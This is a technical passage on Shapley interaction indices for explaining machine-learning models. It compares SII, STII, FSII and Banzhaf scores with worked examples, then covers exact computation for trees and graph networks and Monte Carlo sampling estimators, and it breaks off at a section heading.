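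Under STII, the shares of a ten-feature group's 45 pairs sum to 1, the size of the effect. They sum to 5 under SII, about 2.5 under FSII, and 0.18 under Banzhaf. To stay efficient, k-SII offsets the excess with a term of −0.4 for each of the ten features, and FSII with a term of about −0.15 for each. In a model with many large groups, the k-SII single-feature terms can therefore consist mostly of these corrections.

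All four columns come from Owen's scheme, in which every other feature is present independently with probability p. For a pure effect of t features, the expected second difference is p^(t−2), the chance that the other t − 2 members are all present. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) calls this expectation a weighted Banzhaf interaction. The SII averages it uniformly over p, and the ordinary Banzhaf index sets p = 1/2. STII averages it with weight 2(1 − p), which gives more weight to small coalitions, and FSII uses 6p(1 − p), which gives more weight to medium-sized ones. The Möbius coefficient is the case p = 0.

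For a model with ten features, this scheme gives the following total weights to coalitions of three sizes.

| Other features present | SII | STII | FSII | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0.111 | 0.200 | 0.055 | 0.004 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.152 | 0.273 |
| 8 of 8 | 0.111 | 0.022 | 0.055 | 0.004 |

Choosing an index partly means choosing which coalitions matter. When few features are present, the model's output depends mostly on the removal method. STII puts the most weight on these small coalitions, so it is the most sensitive to a poor choice of baseline or background data.

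### The factor of two in SHAP output

Software adds a difference that has nothing to do with axioms: a SHAP matrix shows half of each pair's SII per cell, so results from two packages can differ by a factor of two. For the three-feature game, the full matrix is:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 17 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 11 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | −2 | 4 |

The rows sum to the Shapley values and the whole matrix sums to 32. The diagonal holds the k-SII terms for single features.

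Ishibashi and Onogi (2025), in *Applying gradient tree boosting to QTL mapping with Shapley additive explanations*, handle this correctly. They search for pairs of genes that jointly affect a trait, such as the date when rice plants flower. Their formula for the "Shapley interaction index" has an extra 2 in the denominator, and they double the result before ranking pairs. Readers therefore can't identify the convention from the name, even when the formula is published. Mixing up the conventions doesn't change the ranking of pairs, but it does make comparisons between pairs and single features wrong. For example, the matrix formula subtracts half of each SII value from a feature's Shapley value, and subtracting the full values instead would change feature 1's term from 8 to −1.

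You can tell which convention a package follows by testing it on a two-feature model that outputs 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise. The SII for the pair is 1, whereas a SHAP matrix has 0.5 in each off-diagonal cell.

### The arguments for and against each index

Dhamdhere and colleagues object that the SII inflates interactions. In their example, a model has three features that each add 1, plus a term c when all three are present. They expect single-feature effects of 1 and an interaction of c divided among the three pairs, which is what STII gives. The SII gives each pair c/2, for a total of 3c/2. They also object that the corrected single-feature terms turn negative for large c, even though each feature adds 1 on its own. They state this term as 1 − c/3, but their definition gives 1 + c/3 − c/2 = 1 − c/6, which turns negative above c = 6 rather than c = 3. The objection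 still holds with 1 − c/6, and it applies equally to FSII, which gives the same terms in this game.

Their other example is a majority vote among three features, with output 1 when at least two are present. The second difference of any pair is 1 without the third feature and −1 with it. The SII averages these to 0, which Dhamdhere and colleagues find absurd for a function that seems to consist entirely of interaction. STII gives each pair 1/3. FSII and Banzhaf also give 0, so the objection applies to most of the indices. A defender of the SII can reply that an average of zero is correct because the two features reinforce each other when the third is absent and replace each other when it is present, although the zero alone shows neither effect.

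Tsai and colleagues reply to STII with a game of eleven workers. A job needs at least two people, each worker contributes 1, and each pair on the job loses p through friction:

v(S) = 0 if s ≤ 1, and v(S) = s − p · s(s − 1)/2 otherwise

They argue that a sensible pair score is close to −p. The second difference is −p whenever at least two other workers are present. It is 2 − p with no others, because the second worker makes the job possible, and −1 − p with one other. The score therefore depends on how much weight an index gives to these two cases. It is 0.2 − p for STII, 0.1 − p for the SII, about 0.009 − p for FSII and about −0.014 − p for Banzhaf. At p = 0.1, the STII score is positive, which implies that workers reinforce each other, the SII score is zero, and the other two are negative, which implies friction.

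One can dispute the target, since needing a second worker is a real form of reinforcement. STII is harder to defend at p = 0.2. The full team of eleven then produces 0, and STII gives 0 to every worker and every pair, even though a team of five produces 3. FSII gives each worker 0.95 and each pair −0.191, which describes the job far better.

FSII also has weaknesses. Tsai and colleagues call the recursive and distribution axioms less natural than the original four, but their uniqueness result also needs an extra assumption, that the index comes from a weighted fit. STII satisfies the same four axioms without coming from such a fit. FSII's single-feature terms are also hard to explain. Fumagalli and colleagues note in *SHAP-IQ* that no simple formula expresses the lower-order terms of FSII as averages of marginal contributions or second differences. Each is a coefficient whose value depends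 on the fit of the whole set of terms.

Banzhaf can also be justified as an approximation. *Approximations of Lovasz extensions and their induced interaction index* (2007) points out that the index can be defined by a least-squares problem as well as by axioms. A pair's index is its coefficient in the best fit by single and pair terms when every coalition counts equally. Thies and colleagues use this fitted version for CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption matches an image, with about 60 to 72 image patches and words as features. The main objection is that the scores don't sum to the game's total. *Dimensions of Power* (2026) attributes this to the fixed weights. It happens even with single features, as in the three-feature game, where the Banzhaf values sum to 29 instead of 32. Another problem is that, when coalitions count equally, most of the weight falls on those containing about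 half the features as n grows. With 72 features, about 95% of a pair's weight falls on coalitions that contain between 27 and 43 of the other 70. The full input, which is usually what people want explained, has almost no influence.

### A comparison on a lung-cancer test

Most of these arguments use invented games. In *Explaining multivariate molecular diagnostic tests via Shapley values*, Roder, Maguire and colleagues (2021) computed three of the measures exactly for VeriStrat, a test in clinical use that predicts a Good or Poor outcome from a lung-cancer patient's blood sample. VeriStrat compares eight features of the sample with those of 26 reference samples and takes a vote among the seven nearest. With only eight features, they could run the classifier on all 256 coalitions for each of 256 patients. They set v to 1 for Good, −1 for Poor and 0 for the empty coalition.

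For 39% of the Good results and 19% of the Poor ones, every nonempty coalition gave the same answer as the full test. In these Good results, each feature has a Shapley value of 1/8. The reported pair scores were −1/14 for the SII, −1/4 for STII and −1 for the Harsanyi dividend (also called the Möbius coefficient). For the Poor results, the signs were reversed.

Part of the spread comes from the factor of two. Roder and colleagues used the SHAP convention for the SII, as they state; the standard value is −1/7. The rest comes from the weights. The second difference is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 at the empty coalition and 0 everywhere else, so each score is minus the index's weight on the empty coalition. By the same calculation, FSII would give −1/12 and Banzhaf −1/64.

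Roder and colleagues found these numbers hard to interpret. They had expected a score that reflects the agreement among all the coalitions, and they blamed the two-valued output, because if one feature already yields Good, a second can't yield anything better. The negative sign makes sense, since either feature makes the other unnecessary. The magnitude is more troubling because it depends entirely on the value 0 that they assigned to a test with no data, and choosing a different index would not fix that. Had they used the average result in this group of patients, about 0.48, every pair score for a Good result of this kind would have shrunk by almost half.

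Another proposed quantity is the part of feature j's Shapley value that comes from coalitions containing i. It is zero for these patients because adding j to a coalition that contains i never changes the model's output. It can help a laboratory decide whether a second measurement is worth adding to one it already has. But it isn't symmetric in i and j, and it doesn't measure interaction, because it is generally nonzero even when the two features contribute independently.

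### A rule for choosing

The SII is a good default for questions about pairs alone, such as which two inputs interact most strongly. Users of Shapley values can interpret it, and it gives equal weight to every coalition size. If the explanation must also list single features and sum to the prediction, k-SII keeps the same pair scores, but the report should warn readers that a single-feature term can be negative even if the feature never lowers the output.

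STII is the better choice when the single-feature terms must measure the effect of each feature alone, provided that the model's output is still meaningful with almost all features removed. FSII suits explanations that serve as a simple approximation of the model, for instance to predict how its output changes when someone deletes several words from a text. Banzhaf suits the same purpose when all coalitions matter equally and the terms don't need to add up to the model's output.

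The analyst should choose an index before looking at the scores, since having five to choose from makes it easier to find an appealing result. A second index is still a useful check afterwards. If the SII and STII of a pair differ, the pair must belong to at least one larger group with an effect of its own. Each group of t features containing the pair adds (t − 2)/(t(t − 1)) times its coefficient to the difference, SII minus STII. In the three-feature game, the full group has a coefficient of 12 and adds 12/6 = 2, which is the gap between the SII of 12 and the STII of 10. Equal scores don't prove that there are no such groups, because contributions with opposite signs can cancel.

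## When exact computation makes sampling unnecessary

Together, v and the index determine one correct score for every pair. Sampling only estimates that score, so it makes sense to check first whether it can be computed exactly. This is often possible for models with up to about 20 features, for tree ensembles of almost any size, and for a few kinds of neural network whose structure limits which inputs can interact.

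### Evaluating every coalition

Full enumeration, which evaluates v on all 2^n coalitions, works for any model, index and removal method. Thies and colleagues enumerated games of up to 25 features (33,554,432 coalitions) for their 2026 benchmark. For larger games, they used the exact methods for trees and graphs described below.

The run time is the number of coalitions multiplied by the time per evaluation of v. Under marginal removal with 100 background rows, a model that takes 0.1 milliseconds per row takes 10 milliseconds per coalition.

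| Features | Coalitions | 0.1 ms per evaluation | 10 ms | 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1 seconds | 10 seconds | 17 minutes |
| 16 | 65,536 | 7 seconds | 11 minutes | 18 hours |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1.7 minutes | 2.9 hours | 12 days |
| 25 | 33,554,432 | 56 minutes | 3.9 days | 1.1 years |

These times are for one explained row, and running coalitions in parallel divides them.

The number of features n that exact computation must include can be smaller than the number of columns. Under baseline or marginal removal, a feature that the model never uses doesn't change the value of any coalition, so it can be left out without altering the other scores. A sparse model trained on 40 columns that uses only 15 needs 2^15 = 32,768 coalitions. With a fixed baseline, features already at their baseline value can be left out too.

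Saving the table of values is useful because every index can be computed from it without further model calls. Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024) saved these tables for all their benchmark games with up to 16 players, and their package, *shapiq*, computes 18 indices and related quantities from such a table.

### How a tree breaks up into simple games

Tree ensembles allow exact answers far beyond 25 features. Take one tree, one row to explain and one background row. Each coalition produces a mixed row, with the explained row's values for the present features and the background row's values for the rest. For a given leaf, each feature on the path falls into one of four cases:

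- Both rows satisfy all the path's conditions on the feature, so it has no influence on whether the mixed row reaches the leaf.
- Only the explained row satisfies them, so the feature must be present.
- Only the background row satisfies them, so the feature must be absent.
- Neither row satisfies them, so no coalition reaches the leaf.

A coalition therefore reaches the leaf only if it contains every feature in one set, R, and none in another, L. The leaf defines a small game that equals the leaf's value c for those coalitions and 0 for the others. Each coalition reaches exactly one leaf, so v is the sum of these games. Because the SII is linear, the tree's SII is the sum of the leaves' SIIs.

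A leaf's index has a simple formula. It is zero unless i and j both belong to R or L. Otherwise, let u be the number of the two that belong to L, a the number of other features in R, and b the number of other features in L. The leaf contributes

c · (−1)^u · a! · b! / (a + b + 1)!

The sign comes from the second difference. If i and j must both be present, only v(S ∪ {i, j}) can be nonzero, and if both must be absent, only v(S) can be. Both terms have a plus sign. If one must be present and the other absent, the only term that can be nonzero has a minus sign. The fraction comes from the random orders that define the SII. The pair, treated as one feature, must join after the a features that have to be present and before the b features that have to be absent. This happens in a! · b! of the (a + b + 1)! orders of the pair and these features.

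For example, a small tree for disease risk splits on fever first and outputs 10 for patients without it. Patients with fever and cough get 80. Those with fever but no cough get 40 if they are over 60 and 20 if they are younger. We want to explain the prediction for a patient over 60 with a fever and a cough, using a younger patient with neither symptom as the background.

| Leaf value | Must be present | Must be absent | Fever and cough | Fever and age | Cough and age |
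|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | none | fever | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | fever | cough, age | −10 | −10 | 10 |
| 40 | fever, age | cough | −20 | 20 | −20 |
| 80 | fever, cough | none | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| SII | | | 50 | 10 | −10 |

The third row requires fever to be present and cough absent, so it contributes negatively to their interaction. Age must join before the pair, which happens in half the orders, so the contribution is −40/2 = −20. Enumeration gives the same total for fever and cough, since the second difference is 60 without age and 40 with it, for an average of 50.

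Marginal removal repeats the calculation for each background row and averages the results. Suppose a second background patient has a fever but no cough and is under 60. Fever then has no influence, and the three scores are 0, 0 and −20. The averages over both background patients are 25, 5 and −15.

Thies and colleagues use trees as proxies for other models, and they state the formula for these trees, whose inputs record only whether each feature is present. They credit the SII case to Zern, Broelemann and Kasneci (2023), who derived it for ordinary trees with marginal removal. They extend the formula to other indices by changing only the multiplier, which is 1/2^(a+b) for Banzhaf and 2 · a! · (b + 1)! / (a + b + 2)! for STII with maximum order two.

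The time per pair grows in proportion to the number of nodes in the ensemble. A program can also go through the leaves once and update only the pairs of features that occur together on each path. A leaf at depth 6 involves at most 6 features, and so at most 15 pairs. An ensemble of 500 such trees with 64 leaves each therefore needs at most 480,000 updates per background row, regardless of how many features the model has.

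This works only if the ensemble's output is a sum or average of its trees' outputs. For a boosted classifier, the exact scores are therefore interactions in log-odds, and they cannot be rescaled into interactions in probability.

### TreeSHAP and path-dependent removal

The best-known tree algorithms instead use path-dependent removal. When a coalition lacks the feature at a split, they follow both branches and weight each by the share of training rows that went that way. The tree already stores the row counts for these weights, so the method needs no background data.

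Lundberg and colleagues used this removal for their SHAP interaction values, which their algorithm obtains by computing Shapley values twice, once with one feature fixed as present and once with it fixed as absent. *Beyond TreeSHAP* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2024) extended exact computation to feature groups of any size with the TreeSHAP-IQ algorithm, which traverses each tree once per explained row. For pairs, its running time grows with the number of leaves times the depth times n − 1. It ran about 10,000 times faster than a naive computation on a credit dataset with 20 features, but no faster on California housing, which has eight. TreeSHAP-IQ can also handle marginal removal, which multiplies the running time by the number of background rows, but its developers recommend the algorithm of Zern and colleagues for that.

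*Quadrature-TreeSHAP* uses Owen's formula for the SII to speed up the path-dependent calculation. For a path with d distinct features, the expected second difference is a polynomial of degree at most d − 2 in the inclusion probability. Any polynomial up to degree 15 can be integrated exactly from its values at eight well-chosen points, so the result is exact, apart from rounding, for paths with up to 17 distinct features. On deeper trees, using more than eight points gave no practical gain in tests of single-feature scores.

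On one large forest-cover model, the new method cut the time to compute interactions for all pairs of features in 100 rows from 2.8 seconds to 0.05 seconds. The median speed-up on a CPU was about 13-fold. For an image model with 784 features and trees up to 52 levels deep, the new method took 3.4 seconds, while the old one exceeded the 600-second limit. The developers have merged the CPU version into XGBoost, a widely used library for boosted trees, for the release after 3.2.0.

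Path-dependent removal is fast, which is the main argument for using it. Its main drawback, which *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* acknowledges, is that two trees that compute the same function can get different explanations. Suppose that, of ten training patients, three have fever and cough, three have only fever, one has only cough and three have neither. A tree outputs 100 for patients with both symptoms and 0 for everyone else. It can split on either symptom first without changing any prediction.

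| Removal | v(∅) | v(fever) | v(cough) | v(both) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, fever split first | 30 | 50 | 60 | 100 | 20 |
| Path-dependent, cough split first | 30 | 40 | 75 | 100 | 15 |
| Marginal | 30 | 40 | 60 | 100 | 30 |
| Conditional | 30 | 50 | 75 | 100 | 5 |

If the tree splits on fever first, v(fever) equals the conditional value and v(cough) equals the marginal value; if it splits on cough first, these are swapped. Path-dependent removal therefore mixes the two definitions, and which one applies where depends on the layout of the tree. It is good enough for quickly screening pairs, but marginal removal with stated background rows is safer for scores that someone will interpret or compare between models.

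### Models without larger groups

If a model contains only terms that involve one or two features, then under baseline or marginal removal, v has no Möbius coefficients for groups of three or more. A pair's second difference is then the same for every coalition, so four evaluations of v give the pair's exact score under any of the five indices. Scoring all pairs requires evaluating v only on coalitions with at most two members. For 50 features, that is 1,276 coalitions instead of about 10^15.

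Richman, Scognamiglio and Wüthrich (2025), in *Tree-like Pairwise Interaction Networks*, built a neural network of this kind for insurance pricing. It adds up one learned term per feature and one per pair, then applies an exponential to get the expected claim frequency. On French motor insurance data with nine features, an average of ten such networks had a test loss of 23.667, compared with 23.711 for the best earlier network in their comparison, so leaving out higher-order interactions did not reduce accuracy there. An additive model without interactions scored 23.956.

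The paper uses the network's structure to compute exact Shapley values, not interaction indices. One order of the features and its reverse are enough, because each pair's joint effect goes to one feature in the first order and to the other in the second. Explaining 100 predictions with 2,000 background rows took 23 seconds on a laptop. Interaction indices are just as easy to compute, since each pair's index depends on a single term of the network. Both results apply to the network's output before the exponential is applied. On the frequency scale, the terms multiply, so larger groups of features can interact.

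Boosted trees with at most two splits on any path have the same property in log-odds. If a model allows interactions among up to three features, evaluating the coalitions with at most three members is enough to compute the indices exactly. With 20 features, there are 1,351 such coalitions.

### Graph neural networks

A graph neural network repeatedly updates the state of each node in a graph, such as an atom in a molecule, using information from neighbouring nodes. After two rounds, a node's state depends only on its neighbourhood, meaning the nodes within two steps of it. Suppose the players are the nodes, removal replaces a node's features with a baseline but keeps the edges, and the output is a linear function of the summed node states. Then v is a sum of games, one per node, each involving only that node's neighbourhood. A group that doesn't fit inside any one neighbourhood has a Möbius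 coefficient of zero.

GraphSHAP-IQ, the algorithm in *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (2025), uses this locality. Its computation grows exponentially with the size of the largest neighbourhood instead of the whole graph. For a molecule with 40 atoms and neighbourhoods of at most ten atoms, enumerating each neighbourhood separately requires at most 40 · 2^10 = 40,960 coalitions, compared with about 10^12 for the full graph. In dense graphs or with many rounds of updates, a neighbourhood soon covers the whole graph and the saving disappears. A nonlinear final step, such as conversion to a probability, also lets distant nodes interact.

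### Tensor-network surrogates

A tensor network is a compressed representation of a very large table of numbers. In *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks*, Heidari, Li and Rabusseau (2026) fit one to a model's behaviour near the row of interest and compute interactions from this surrogate. They give all features outside the pair the same partial membership t, which makes the pair's second difference a polynomial in t. For n features, 4(n − 1) evaluations of the surrogate determine this polynomial and therefore the pair's SII.

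The computed SII is exact only for the surrogate. If the surrogate's v is within ε of the model's v on every coalition, the SII is off by at most 4ε, because each second difference combines four values. This error can be large relative to a pairwise interaction, which is often a small difference between large numbers. Verifying ε requires evaluating every coalition.

On a diabetes dataset with ten features, Heidari and colleagues compared the results with exact scores by cosine similarity, where 1 means that two lists of scores are proportional. The similarity was 0.994 for single features but only 0.637 for pairs. Fitting took few model calls, about 250 for a group of 100 neighbouring rows, but full enumeration would need just 1,024 coalitions per row and would avoid this error.

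*TN-SHAP-G* arranges the tensor network to match the input graph and does much better, with average similarities of 0.96 and 0.97 for pairs on two sets of small molecules. But in its comparison with GraphSHAP-IQ on 20 molecules, a single explanation took 198 seconds with the surrogate, including training, and 12 seconds with the exact method. The surrogate was faster on most molecules only after 50 repeated queries about the same molecule. A training set-up that needed less computation reduced this to about five queries, but an analyst who saves the exact coefficients has no reason to repeat the query. The surrogate makes more sense when exact computation is too slow for the graph or the analyst can only query the model from outside.

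### When to sample

The decision depends on the model, the removal method and the output, and it's best to check the options in this order:

1. Count the features that the model uses, and multiply 2^n by the measured time per evaluation and the number of rows to explain. If the result is affordable, enumerate.
2. If the model is a tree ensemble and the output is the sum or average of its trees, use a tree algorithm. Choose marginal removal unless speed matters more than a definition that is independent of the tree's layout.
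3. If the model's structure rules out large groups, evaluate only the coalitions that can matter. This requires baseline or marginal removal and an output taken before any nonlinear final step.
4. Otherwise, sample.

The last case covers most neural networks with more than about 20 to 25 inputs, boosted classifiers of that size when the explained output is a probability, and nearly every large model under conditional removal. It also includes tensor-network surrogates, because their error relative to the original model needs the same testing as sampling error.

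## Monte Carlo estimation by sampling second differences

The simplest way to estimate the SII is to draw random coalitions and average their second differences.

### Sampling one pair

For features i and j in a model with n features, the direct estimator works as follows:

1. Draw a size s from 0, 1, …, n − 2, with probability 1/(n − 1) each.
2. Draw a coalition S of that size from the other n − 2 features, with equal probability for every coalition of size s.
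3. Evaluate v at S, S ∪ {i}, S ∪ {j} and S ∪ {i, j}, and compute the second difference Δ(S).
4. Repeat m times and average the results.

The estimator is unbiased, because a particular coalition S of size s comes up with probability

1/(n − 1) · 1/C(n − 2, s) = s!(n − s − 2)! / (n − 1)!

where C(n − 2, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. This probability is exactly the weight of S in the SII formula, so the expected value of one draw is the SII, and the average of m draws has the same expected value. The argument needs no assumption about the model.

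Let σ be the standard deviation of Δ(S) over these random coalitions. The average of m independent draws has standard error σ/√m. In practice σ is unknown, so we estimate it with the sample standard deviation of the m second differences. The number of features affects the error only through σ. If v is a probability, every second difference lies between −2 and 2, so σ is at most 2 however many features the model has.

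In the three-feature game, a draw for features 1 and 2 is 6 or 18 with equal probability, so the draws have mean 12, which is the true value, and standard deviation σ = 6. Suppose the first four draws are 18, 6, 18 and 18. Their average is 15 and their sample standard deviation is 6, so the estimated standard error is 6/√4 = 3, and the true value is one standard error away from the estimate. A hundred draws reduce the standard error to 0.6, and four hundred reduce it to 0.3.

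The estimated standard error is unreliable when the second difference is nonzero for only a few coalitions. Gutiérrez and colleagues test their sampling methods on a game with 100 features in which v depends only on the size of the coalition. It is piecewise linear and rises more steeply after sizes 50, 80 and 95. The second difference of any pair is therefore 1/300 when 49 other features are present, 1/120 when 79 are, 1/30 when 94 are, and zero otherwise. This gives an SII of (1/300 + 1/120 + 1/30)/99 = 1/2200.

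The second difference is nonzero for only 3 of the 99 possible sizes. With 50 draws, there is a 21% chance that every sampled difference is zero, which gives an estimated interaction of 0 with a standard error of 0. Since σ is 7.6 times the index, reducing the standard error to a tenth of the index takes about 5,700 draws, or 23,000 evaluations of v, for one pair.

### The equal-probability error

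Replacing the first two steps with a coin flip for each of the other features estimates the Banzhaf interaction index instead of the SII, because every coalition then has the same probability, 1/2^(n−2). This mistake is easy to make because "a random subset" usually means one drawn this way, and *Gene–gene interaction detection with deep learning* describes its Shapley score in these terms.

With 65 features, each pair has 63 others. The SII gives each coalition size from 0 to 63 a probability of 1/64, so the size falls between 24 and 39 25% of the time. If a fair coin flip decides whether to include each of the other features, the size has a mean of 31.5 and a standard deviation of about 4, and it falls in that range about 96% of the time. The empty coalition has a probability of 1/64 under the SII but 1/2^63 under coin flips, so no realistic number of coin-flip draws will include it.

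More draws don't help, because the estimate from coin flips converges to the wrong number. In the 100-feature game, coin flips almost never produce a coalition of 79 or 94 features, and the average settles at about 0.00027 instead of 0.00045. Reweighting the draws afterwards is correct in theory but useless here, because with 65 features an empty coalition would need a weight of about 10^17 to make up for its rarity.

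Coin flips give the correct distribution if each draw uses a new probability t, chosen uniformly between 0 and 1, and includes each feature outside the pair independently with probability t. Averaged over t, every subset size then has probability 1/(n − 1), as required. This sampler follows from Owen's formula, and the incorrect version amounts to fixing t at 1/2.

The same code can estimate the pair terms of the other indices if t is drawn from a different distribution. For STII, t should be the smaller of two uniform random numbers, and for FSII, the median of three. These choices reproduce the weights 2(1 − t) and 6t(1 − t) from Owen's scheme.

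The error doesn't affect the result in the three-feature game, because each pair has only one other feature, and including it with probability 1/2 is correct. It does affect the result in a four-feature game where v is 1 when all four features are present and 0 otherwise. The SII of each pair is 1/3, but code with the error converges to 1/4.

### Sampling orders of the features

Direct sampling treats each pair separately, but a single random order of all n features can provide samples for many pairs. Suppose i and j are next to each other in the order, and let S be the set of features ahead of both. Given that i and j are neighbours, the order is equivalent to a random order that treats the pair as a single element, as in the definition of the SII, so Δ(S) is a valid draw for the pair. Gutiérrez and colleagues use this to update the estimates for all n − 1 neighbouring pairs in every order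 they draw.

Pairs that are not neighbours get no update. A given pair is adjacent in a fraction 2/n of all orders, so the sum of its second differences must be divided by the number of sampled orders in which it was adjacent. Dividing by the total number of sampled orders makes every estimate too small by a factor of n/2, which is 25 for 50 features. Fumagalli and colleagues omit the factor n/2 from their formula for this method, but their pseudocode divides by the correct count. Dividing by the total and then multiplying by n/2 also removes the bias, but random variation in the count adds noise to the estimate. Dividing by the count gives the exact value after a single update if the pair belongs to no larger group with an effect of its own.

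For STII, i and j don't have to be adjacent in the order. The index uses the features that precede both of them, so every order updates the estimate for every pair. Dhamdhere and colleagues suggest sampling orders in this way as a fast approximation. In their experiments, they instead applied the exact formula only to features with high single-feature scores, which can miss a pair whose members have low scores.

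The next table lists the second differences that each method records in the three-feature game. A dash marks a pair that is not adjacent.

| Order | SII: 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 3 | STII: 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 6 | – | 12 | 6 | 0 | 12 |
| 1, 3, 2 | – | 0 | 12 | 6 | 0 | 12 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 6 | 12 | – | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 1 | – | 12 | 0 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
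| 3, 1, 2 | 18 | 0 | – | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 18 | – | 0 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 12 | 6 | 6 | 10 | 4 | 4 |

Each SII column averages four entries, and dividing the sums by all six orders instead would give 8, 4 and 4. In the STII columns, every row sums to 18, which is the total of 32 minus the single-feature terms of 10, 4 and 0. STII estimates from orders therefore satisfy efficiency exactly after any number of draws, even while the estimates for individual pairs are far from their true values.

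### What one sample of every pair costs

Direct sampling uses four evaluations per draw, so one draw for each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs requires 2n(n − 1) evaluations.

Sampling an order takes fewer evaluations per pair because neighbouring pairs share coalitions. Adding the features in order, from the empty coalition to the full one, takes n + 1 evaluations and gives three of the four values needed for each neighbouring pair. The fourth is the value of the coalition that contains the later feature of the pair but not the earlier one. Computing it for every neighbouring pair takes another n − 1 evaluations, for a total of 2n. Each order updates n − 1 pairs, so an average of one sample per pair takes n/2 orders, or n² evaluations.

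For STII, every value needed except that of the empty coalition has the form v(P ∪ {j}), where P is the set of the first p features in the order and j is any later feature. There are n such coalitions for p = 0, n − 1 for p = 1, and so on down to one, so the total including the empty coalition is n(n + 1)/2 + 1.

| Method | Evaluations for one sample of every pair | With 50 features |
|---|---|---|
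| Direct sampling | 2n(n − 1) | 4,900 |
| Orders, SII | n², on average | 2,500 |
| Orders, STII | n(n + 1)/2 + 1 | 1,276 |

These reductions depend on storing values within an order. Fumagalli and colleagues assume no storage and count 4(n − 1) evaluations per order for SII and 2n(n − 1) for STII. With 50 features, both methods then need 4,900 evaluations to sample every pair once, the same as direct sampling.

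For any one pair, an update from an order is as informative as a direct draw, and the standard error formula applies with m equal to the number of updates. But the errors for different pairs are no longer independent, because they come from the same orders. This matters when adding the estimates for several pairs or testing whether one pair's index is larger than another's.

The n² figure is also only an average. After 100 random orders of 50 features, a pair has four updates on average, but about 21 of the 1,225 pairs have none. When n is even, some sets of n/2 orders make every pair adjacent exactly once. With four features, the orders 1, 2, 4, 3 and 2, 3, 1, 4 do this. Shuffling the feature labels before each new set keeps the estimates unbiased, and 25 orders then cover all pairs of 50 features.

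SII orders ignore most pairs, while STII orders use them all. Using every pair for the SII requires a correction, because the set ahead of two features that are far apart tends to be small, which gives the second differences the wrong distribution. The correction is to multiply each second difference by n/(2(n − s − 1)), where s is the size of the set ahead of both features. In the three-feature game, the factors are 3/4 for the empty coalition and 3/2 for one feature, and averaging over the six orders gives features 1 and 2 an SII of (4 · 6 · 3/4 + 2 · 18 · 3/2)/6 = 12. Using every pair this way gains nothing overall, because the factor reaches n/2 for the largest coalitions. With 50 features, it multiplies the mean square of a draw by about 2.3 if second differences are equally large at every size, while the number of coalition evaluations per second difference falls by a factor of only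 1.96.

Tsai and colleagues used sampling by orders to explain a language model's classification of movie reviews with 15 words each, and counted evaluations until the average squared error per pair fell below 0.001, a typical error of about 0.03 in the predicted probability. SII needed 3,960 evaluations and STII 2,781, compared with 32,768 to enumerate every coalition. For a boosted-tree model with 17 features, SII needed 10,422 and STII 7,368, compared with 131,072 for enumeration. All of these methods still leave much of the information unused, because each v(S) enters the exact SII of every pair. Sample reuse takes advantage of this by using each evaluation for every pair.

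### Spreading the draws over coalition sizes

Drawing the coalition size s at random adds variance because the average second difference can vary with size. Stratified sampling easily removes this variance by drawing the same number of coalitions of each size, averaging within each size, and then averaging the n − 1 results. Only the variance within each size remains, so with the same number of draws, its variance is never higher than that of direct sampling.

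In the 100-feature game, the second difference depends only on the coalition's size, so one draw per size gives the exact answer with 396 evaluations. In the three-feature game, features 1 and 2 have only one coalition of each size, so two draws are enough. Sampling each size separately helps little if second differences vary as much within a size as between sizes.

One draw per coalition size takes 4(n − 1) evaluations per pair. For 50 features, that is 196 evaluations per pair and about 240,000 for all pairs. With fewer draws per pair, say m, the analyst can divide the interval from 0 to 1 into m equal parts, draw one inclusion probability t from each part, and use each t to build one coalition.

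Gutiérrez and colleagues give more draws to the sizes where second differences vary most. They spend half of the budget on equal numbers of draws for every pair and size, estimate the variance of each group, and distribute the rest so that each group's total number of draws is proportional to its variance. They call this the optimum allocation, but making the numbers proportional to the standard deviation minimizes the total squared error. Suppose a pair has 100 draws to divide between two sizes with standard deviations of 1 and 3. An equal split gives a variance of (1/50 + 9/50)/4 = 0.05. Their rule assigns 10 and 90 draws, which also gives (1/10 + 9/90)/4 = 0.05. Making the draws proportional to the standard deviation assigns 25 and 75, which gives (1/25 + 9/75)/4 = 0.04.

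Allocation by variance always has the same total squared error as an equal split, but it evens out the standard errors across pairs. This may be useful if no pair's estimate should be much less certain than the others. Either rule works well only if the first-stage draws capture the variation. A size at which second differences are almost always zero can look constant after a few draws and so receive no more draws.

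### Pairing each coalition with its complement

Another option is to pair each sampled coalition S with S′, its complement among the other n − 2 features. If S has size s, then S′ has size n − 2 − s. The SII gives these sizes equal weight, so S′ is also a valid draw and the average of Δ(S) and Δ(S′) is unbiased. The two draws take eight evaluations, the same as two independent ones. If ρ is the correlation between Δ(S) and Δ(S′), the variance of their average is (1 + ρ) times that of the average of two independent draws. Pairing therefore helps when Δ(S′) tends to be low where Δ(S) is high.

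This is what happens when triples dominate. If no group of four or more features has an effect of its own, Δ(S) is the pair's Möbius coefficient plus the coefficients m(i, j, k) for every k in S. Each k belongs to either S or S′, so the average of the two is always

m(i, j) + ½ · Σ m(i, j, k), summed over all other features k

which is the exact SII. One coalition and its complement are then enough. In the three-feature game, the complement of ∅ is {3}, and (6 + 18)/2 = 12.

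Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) prove the corresponding result for single features in *Shapley Values*. If no group of more than two features has an effect, one order and its reverse give exact Shapley values. Reversing an order also works for the SII, because neighbouring features stay neighbours and the features that followed them now come before them.

Pairing can also waste half of the evaluations. This happens when the second difference is high for very small and very large coalitions and low for medium-sized ones, because Δ(S) and Δ(S′) are then nearly equal and ρ is close to 1. For STII, plain pairing gives the wrong value because STII gives small coalitions more weight than large ones. In the three-feature game, it would return 12 instead of 10.

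### Using the same background rows in all four evaluations

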